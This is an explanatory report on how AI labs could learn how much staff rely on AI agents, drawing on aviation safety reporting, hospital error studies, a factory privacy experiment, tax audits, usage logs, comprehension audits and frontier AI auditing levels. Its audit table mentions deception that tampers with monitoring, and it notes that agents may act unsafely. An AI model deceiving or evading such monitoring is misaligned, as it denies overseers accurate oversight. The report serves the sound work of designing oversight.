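US pilots can safely admit to some violations. An investigation of a 1974 airline crash found that people in aviation weren't sharing information about hazards, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

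A pilot who mishears an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high can describe the mistake on a form and send it to NASA, which can't punish her, instead of to the FAA. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) also invites reports from air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else who sees a safety problem.

At NASA, the report goes to analysts who are pilots or retired controllers and mechanics. The name of the person who filed it is on a strip attached to the form, so they can contact her if something is unclear. NASA then sends the strip back to her without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify her or the people she mentions, so it keeps the account without knowing who filed it. The deletion normally happens within 72 hours, according to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules.

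The FAA may still learn about the mistake from someone else, such as a controller who saw it on radar. It can then investigate and formally find that she broke the rules. But if she can prove that she filed a report, the FAA won't fine her or suspend her license, provided that

- she broke the rule by accident
- the event was not a crime or an accident, and did not show that she lacked the skill or qualifications to fly
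- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years
- she sent the report within 10 days of the event, or of when she learned or should have learned of the violation.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, which explains the policy to drone operators, says the FAA treats a report as evidence of "a constructive attitude." The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes those reports to the relevant agencies with the names attached.

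People send in tens of thousands of reports a year, according to Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report*. This shows that many people find reporting worthwhile, but it doesn't show what share of mistakes they report. The total would rise if there were more flights, if both pilots in a cockpit reported the same event, or if more people learned about the waiver. Ready for Takeoff's *Get Out of Jail Free* notes that NASA cautions against using the reports for statistics because people choose whether to report.

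The waiver probably does more to encourage reports of mistakes that someone else saw. A pilot who knows that a controller saw her mistake can report it to avoid a penalty. If nobody noticed, she can avoid the penalty by saying nothing, so her main reason to report is to help others. Similarly, a promise not to punish a worker who hides automation would give her little reason to report it if she doesn't expect anyone to find out.

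### When more reports are good news

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* describes a study by Amy Edmondson, published in 1996, that found more drug errors in hospital units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly, with a correlation of 0.74. Edmondson had expected units with better leadership to make fewer errors. Over six months, investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days.

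Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report their errors. In support of this, the correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports but 0.31 for those that also turned up in patients' charts, and with only eight units the weaker correlation could easily be chance. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates apart from one unit. Drug harm that did not involve a human error showed no link with leadership, so the better-led units probably didn't just have patients who were more vulnerable to drugs.

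The study can't show that the better-led units made fewer errors, because nobody knew how many errors there were. But it shows how counting reports could mislead a manager. Suppose a unit makes 100 errors a month and its nurses report 20 of them. A new manager makes it safer to speak up, and the nurses start catching each other's mistakes. The unit now makes 80 errors a month and the nurses report 40. Reports have doubled, although errors have fallen by a fifth.

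To tell the difference, the hospital needs to estimate the share of errors that nurses report. If a separate check of patients' charts finds 50 errors, and nurses had already reported 10 of them, the share is about 20%. This assumes that nurses are as likely to report the errors that show up on charts as the ones that don't. Similarly, if an AI lab's staff suddenly reported twice as many saved hours, the lab could time a sample of jobs and see how much of the saving staff had already reported.

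Edmondson's later work developed the idea of psychological safety, the sense that people can admit a mistake without humiliation or punishment. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes a nurse in a punitive unit who said she was treated like a naughty toddler after a mistake. In more open units, managers talked to staff about their own mistakes. Edmondson found that units in the same hospital could differ widely, and attributed the differences to work groups of about four to 20 people rather than to the culture of the whole organization. If AI labs are similar, a promise from the chief executive may matter less than how a team's leader reacts the first time someone admits that an agent did the work.

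Later studies of hospital safety face the same problem. For example, in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, Vogus and Sutcliffe examined how nurses' safety practices and trust in their leaders affect reported medication errors. A low number of reported errors could mean that a unit is careful or that its nurses don't report errors.

### Why it is harder to report a time saving

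A pilot who flew at the wrong altitude has nothing to gain from doing it again, so once the FAA waives the penalty, she loses little by reporting beyond the time it takes to fill in the form. The researcher who automated her weekly evaluation gains eight hours every week, and her manager can promise not to punish her for having kept quiet and still fill those hours with new work. In the earlier example of what a worker would need in return for speaking up, higher targets accounted for 90% of the total, and forgiving past silence would not prevent them.

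The conditions of the aviation waiver would not suit her either. It covers only accidental violations, and automating a job is deliberate. Its 10-day deadline runs from a specific event, but she may have handed over the evaluation gradually, first the scoring and then the written summary. An employer would have to protect deliberate automation and ask staff about it regularly.

NASA's method of removing names may be more useful. A lab could have an outside organization collect reports of time saved, delete the names and pass on only the total. The total is enough for the lab to estimate its speedup, and managers can't take back hours from someone they can't identify. Each researcher would also have less reason to hold back, since her own report would barely change the total. In Cardella and Depew's experiments, there was very little ratchet effect when people were evaluated only as a group.

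This is an inference from aviation and laboratory games, and it has limits. If only one person runs the weekly evaluation, a description of the job would identify her without a name. The total could also hurt everyone. If 200 researchers report saving a total of 1,000 hours a week, the working time of 25 people, leadership may decide it needs 25 fewer. Researchers who expect this could agree to report nothing, much as the operators in Roy's machine shop agreed on a limit. Once the names are removed, nobody can go back and time the work of someone who misjudged how much AI helped.

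### Amnesties for unapproved AI use

An employer could also declare an amnesty, a period in which staff can admit to using unapproved AI tools without punishment. This would work better for getting staff to disclose rule-breaking than time savings. An employee who has pasted company data into a banned chatbot is a little like the pilot, because she mainly fears the penalty.

But she may also want to keep using the chatbot. If it saves her five hours a week and the company blocks it as soon as she comes forward, she loses that time. The employer would have to approve the tool or offer one that works as well. It would also need to say what happens to people who come forward after the deadline. If it holds a new amnesty every year, staff can break the rules and wait for the next one. The FAA avoids this by keeping its program open all the time but giving people only 10 days to report each event.

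An employer could test whether an amnesty works by offering it in randomly chosen departments and comparing admissions there with those elsewhere. Network records of visits to outside chatbots would help show what share of users had come forward.

An amnesty can also make AI use seem to jump in the month when people come forward, even if nobody started using AI that month. A lab could avoid this by asking people when they started and counting each person from that date.

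## Monitoring and audits

An employer that doubts its employees' reports can watch them work, check records that someone else keeps, or send in auditors. Watching is the most direct, but people may hide their best methods while a manager is looking.

### Faster methods behind a curtain

Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied what was then the world's second-largest mobile phone factory, in southern China. Managers could see clearly across the enormous production floors and tell workers' roles by the color of their hats. For a first study, three Chinese-born undergraduates worked on the production lines for a month. Only three senior managers at the plant knew the students were researchers.

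Coworkers soon taught the students faster ways to do their tasks and warned them not to use these when a manager came by. One job was to attach bar-code stickers to circuit-board covers and scan each code. Workers scanned the stickers while they were still lined up on the roll and then applied them in batches, which one student judged to be at least four times as fast as applying them one by one. When a manager approached, workers returned to the slower official method, and no one put ideas in the suggestion boxes.

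These workers had different motives from the operators in Roy's machine shop. The factory paid a flat rate per shift, so a faster method couldn't lead to a lower piece rate. The workers used their tricks to reach their targets rather than to stay under a limit. They expected trouble for departing from the official procedure and felt they couldn't produce the data managers would want before approving a change. A promise about pay or targets might not have persuaded them to share their methods.

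Bernstein returned to run an experiment and planned to make work more visible. But a worker said the line could be much more productive if curtains closed it off, so Bernstein tried that instead. The factory made USB data cards on about 16 lines, each with a day and a night shift. Bernstein chose two lines at random, or four line-shifts, and kept curtains around them for five months in 2009.

| Defect-free units per hour | Before the curtains | With the curtains up | Change |
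|---|---|---|---|
| Four curtained line-shifts | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| 28 other line-shifts | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The difference between the two changes is 24.9 units an hour, or 11.5% of the curtained lines' earlier output. Other estimates, which adjust for differences between lines and between days, are as low as 14.5 units, or about 7%. In the most cautious analysis, which uses only one average before and one after for each line, the gain is 21.2 units, with a plausible range of about 2 to 40.

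People sometimes work harder because they know researchers are studying them. The night shift provides an imperfect check on this effect. Its workers believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, yet their output rose as well. However, crews swapped shifts about once a month.

Behind the curtains, workers helped each other past bottlenecks, learned their neighbors' jobs and tried 16 new ideas in the first week. They also wasted less time performing for visitors. A computer still counted every finished unit, so the factory's analysts noticed the higher output after about a month, and people came inside to find out what had changed. By then, the workers had had time to test their methods.

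The experiment covered only two physical lines in one factory. Bernstein couldn't take the curtains down to see whether output fell again, because the busy season was under way and the factory then moved on to new products. The curtains also gave privacy to whole groups, and privacy for individuals might work differently. Bernstein cites a study of supermarket cashiers who worked faster when in sight of faster colleagues.

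An AI lab could similarly judge teams on their results without asking how they got them. But research has no equivalent of a finished data card, so a speedup might go unnoticed for much longer than a month. A lab also can't ignore how its agents work, since they may do something unsafe. It would have to keep its safety monitoring but limit what managers learn from it about how each person spends the day.

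### Records that someone else keeps

Tax authorities can't watch people earn money, so they rely on reports. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyzed an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

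Taxpayers failed to declare roughly 40% of the income that no one else reported, such as earnings from self-employment, but well under 1% of the income that an employer, a bank or another third party reported. The 40% figure may be too low, since auditors can miss cash that leaves no trace. Third parties report most Danish income, so overall evasion was modest.

In Denmark, past audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more of the income that only they reported. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties reported, because there was almost no evasion of that kind. Most Danes were honest about their wages at least partly because the tax authority already knew what they earned.

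### How large a penalty would have to be

The simplest economic model of deterrence explains why third-party records are so powerful. A worker who cares only about money will stop hiding something if

*p* × *F* ≥ *g*

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is what getting caught would cost her, and *g* is what she gains by hiding. Suppose hiding her automation is worth $1,000, and her employer audits 5% of cases and always finds the truth. The penalty must then be at least

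$1,000 / 0.05 = $20,000

If the audits uncover only half of what people hide, the penalty has to be $40,000.

Few employers could make a worker pay that much, and many workers have more to gain by hiding. The worker in the earlier example needed $12,450 to disclose that she was saving ten hours a week. If her employer audited 5% of cases, it would need a $249,000 penalty to deter her. It could threaten to fire her instead, but losing her job would cost her $60,000 in that example, so the employer would have to catch about 21% of the people who hide automation. She might also doubt the threat, because firing her would mean losing someone who had worked out how to automate the job.

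Heavy penalties also do more harm when auditors make mistakes. Suppose a company audits 50 people, 10 of whom are hiding automation. If auditors wrongly accuse 5% of the 40 honest people, two of them will each owe $20,000. Auditors are likely to make such mistakes when the dispute is about time saved. METR's 2025 trial showed that people can be sincerely wrong about how much time AI saves them, and an auditor could easily mistake a wrong estimate for a lie.

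Better records let an employer raise *p* instead of *F*.

| Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed to deter a $1,000 gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | $20,000 |
| 25% | $4,000 |
| 50% | $2,000 |
| 95% | $1,053 |

If the chance of detection is 95%, the employer can deter hidden automation by taking back little more than the worker gained from it. A Danish worker who leaves part of a salary off a tax return faces a similar chance of being caught, because the return won't match the employer's report.

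### What usage logs record

Usage logs are the closest thing an AI lab has to an employer's report to the tax authority, because the system creates them, not the researcher. If a researcher falsely says she never uses an agent, anyone who checks her log can find out. But the logs don't record how many hours the agent saves her, so the lab still has only her own report of that.

Logs don't cover all AI use. If a researcher asks a rival company's chatbot for help through a personal account, her employer's log won't include it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that to track AI use on a developer's own machine, a company needs the developer's cooperation, internal audits, close surveillance of the machine, or software that guesses whether AI wrote something.

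Automatic tracking can miss a lot of AI use, as public code shows. In the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of the proposed code changes that the paper covers carried an identifiable trace of AI. This is a minimum, because some coding tools leave no mark by default and a common way of combining changes erases the marks that others leave. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They may well use AI more than the average organization in the study, but untraced use could explain much of the gap.

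Usage logs don't measure the quality of work, because an agent can use as many tokens scoring the weekly evaluation wrongly as scoring it correctly.

Logs become less informative when managers use them in appraisals. Some people then run agents for show, as at Meta, while others use AI less, as Almog's freelancers did. In the phone factory, each line had a whiteboard that showed managers its hourly output. One worker wrote 240 units hour after hour without looking at the computer's count. Workers behind the curtains moved their whiteboard outside and kept smoothing its figures for people who might complain. They also asked for a large screen inside that would show the true count, because they wanted accurate numbers for running the line.

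A lab that wants accurate numbers could send its logs to a separate measurement team and keep them out of performance appraisals. This would work only if staff believed the logs would stay with that team.

### Asking people to explain their work

A lab may know that an agent did a piece of research without knowing whether any person understands it. Evidence from public code suggests that human review is becoming less thorough. People have reviewed a steady share of the changes with no sign of AI since early 2024, but they leave fewer comments. Comments per 1,000 lines of reviewed code fell from about 4 in early 2024 to 1.8 by June 2026, and to 1.4 for changes with signs of AI.

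Despite the lower comment rate, reviewers may be as busy as ever and unable to keep up. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code. At 36% to 46% of the old comment rate, that code would still receive 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments as before. Comments are also only a rough sign of attention, because a reviewer can read something carefully and have nothing to add.

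*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that labs test understanding directly. Auditors, preferably from outside the lab, would follow its research and select individual contributions, such as a finished experiment or a change to the way it trains models. A contribution might include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results would be accountable for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

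The auditors would choose some contributions because they were important or showed warning signs, and others at random. If a share *f* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the rate is 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Measuring how common failures are is much harder than finding one. If 4 of the 17 audits find a failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 50%.

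The auditors would study the work without telling the people responsible, then call them to a meeting at short notice so they had little time to cram. The meeting would last perhaps 90 minutes and resemble an oral thesis defense. Contributors could use AI to find and display files but not to analyze anything or answer questions. They would need to understand the design, code and process thoroughly and know the results well. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, which even experts often can't. For each important aspect, only one person in the group would need to be able to answer.

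In one invented case, a team has built a system that trains many versions of a model, scores them and passes on the best. The team leader describes the design well. When asked what happens to runs that stop early, he says the system leaves them out. A colleague checks the code and finds that it gives those runs the median score of the completed runs, so a crashed run could beat a finished one. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit. Its routine measures had all looked healthy, and colleagues had reviewed every change at normal speed. The researcher with the weekly evaluation could face the same question, since her agent is supposed to throw out crashed runs.

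In a second case, an engineer gets a strange test result, repeats the test and reports only the second result. She can't justify leaving out the first, but she passes the audit because she understands what she did and what might have gone wrong. The audit is meant to catch people who don't know what they have built, not people who made a poor scientific decision.

A team could pass the audit, pass on condition that it fixes a gap, or fail. After a failure, the lab would have to pause releases of any system that depended on the work until auditors confirmed that the team understood it. A whole unit could lose permission to release anything after repeated failures. Individuals would face no discipline, and teams could appeal.

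This avoids one problem with the deterrence condition. No lab could fine a researcher $249,000, but a delayed release could easily cost the lab more than that, so even rare audits might make the lab care. Managers would then be under pressure to give people time to understand their agents' work, but they might also coach staff for the audits or lobby for easier ones.

The audits would test understanding, not speedup. A researcher who does her evaluation by hand in ten hours and one who supervises an agent for two could both pass. Preparing for the audit might reduce the speedup. If the second researcher spends three more hours a week reading the agent's scoring code, her speedup over working by hand falls from fivefold to twofold. That may be worthwhile for the lab, but someone looking only at her output would see a decline.

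Auditors who read the work's history might also discover how much of it an agent had done. Their reports would go to management, so a researcher who had hidden her automation could be found out and lose the free time it gave her, even if nobody disciplined her.

No frontier lab has tried such audits yet. The proposed pilot would run 22 audits over about three months, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of contributions would fail. It would take around 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 45 and 7 hours per audit, not counting auditor training and access setup. If nobody failed, the lab couldn't tell whether its staff understood their work or the questions were too easy.

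### How much auditors can see

What auditors can check depends on what a lab lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of safety and security. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, some internal documents, the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
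| 2: moderate | Months | Records of computing power, samples of training logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, internal messages about safety and security, authority to examine any decision | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
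| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. A comprehension audit would need roughly the second level, because the auditors must know the lab well enough to ask good questions.

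These levels give some idea of what auditing a research speedup would take, though they are not designed for that purpose. At the first level, auditors would mostly have to accept a company's figure. At the second, they could interview staff, check how the company had divided its computing power and probably repeat the calculation behind the figure. They might discover, for example, that an estimate of "less than two" came from the most flattering of several methods.

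Even the fourth level, which is meant to catch secret training runs, wouldn't reveal how long the researcher's evaluation used to take if nobody wrote that down. Auditors would have to ask the lab to time some jobs with and without agents.

Cost is probably the weakest objection to audits at the largest labs, since a few million dollars is little compared with what they spend on computing. Skilled auditors are harder to find, because they need to understand the work about as well as the staff do and the labs are competing to hire the same experts. A failed audit that delays a release could also cost far more than the audit itself, which gives a lab in a close race a reason to weaken the rules.

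Confidentiality is a more serious problem. Someone with deep access could leak a model or a research method, and an auditor who works for several labs could carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing from company mergers, in which small teams examine confidential records in a closed environment and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested software that protects each side's secrets during an evaluation, but only on small systems that weren't in real use.

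These precautions protect the lab but limit what everyone else learns. The full report might go only to the company's board and executives, and sometimes a regulator, while the public gets a summary. In that summary, the auditors could confirm that they had checked the speedup estimate but leave out the number.

Labs usually choose and pay their own auditors, and this objection is the hardest to answer. An auditor who wants to be hired again, or needs continued access for research, has a reason to be lenient. Paying the same fee whatever the result doesn't remove this incentive. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their yearly fees. A firm that audited only AI labs would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15%, and there are few frontier labs.

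Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the lab they audit and make people wait before moving between a lab and its auditor. From the third level up, someone other than the lab would have to pay for the audit. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 on new ways to pay for audits. Several of them work for organizations that already assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the pressures on auditors well but might also gain from a larger market for audits.

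OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Neither promise includes testing whether staff understand their agents' work. As long as access is voluntary, a lab can also cut off an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.
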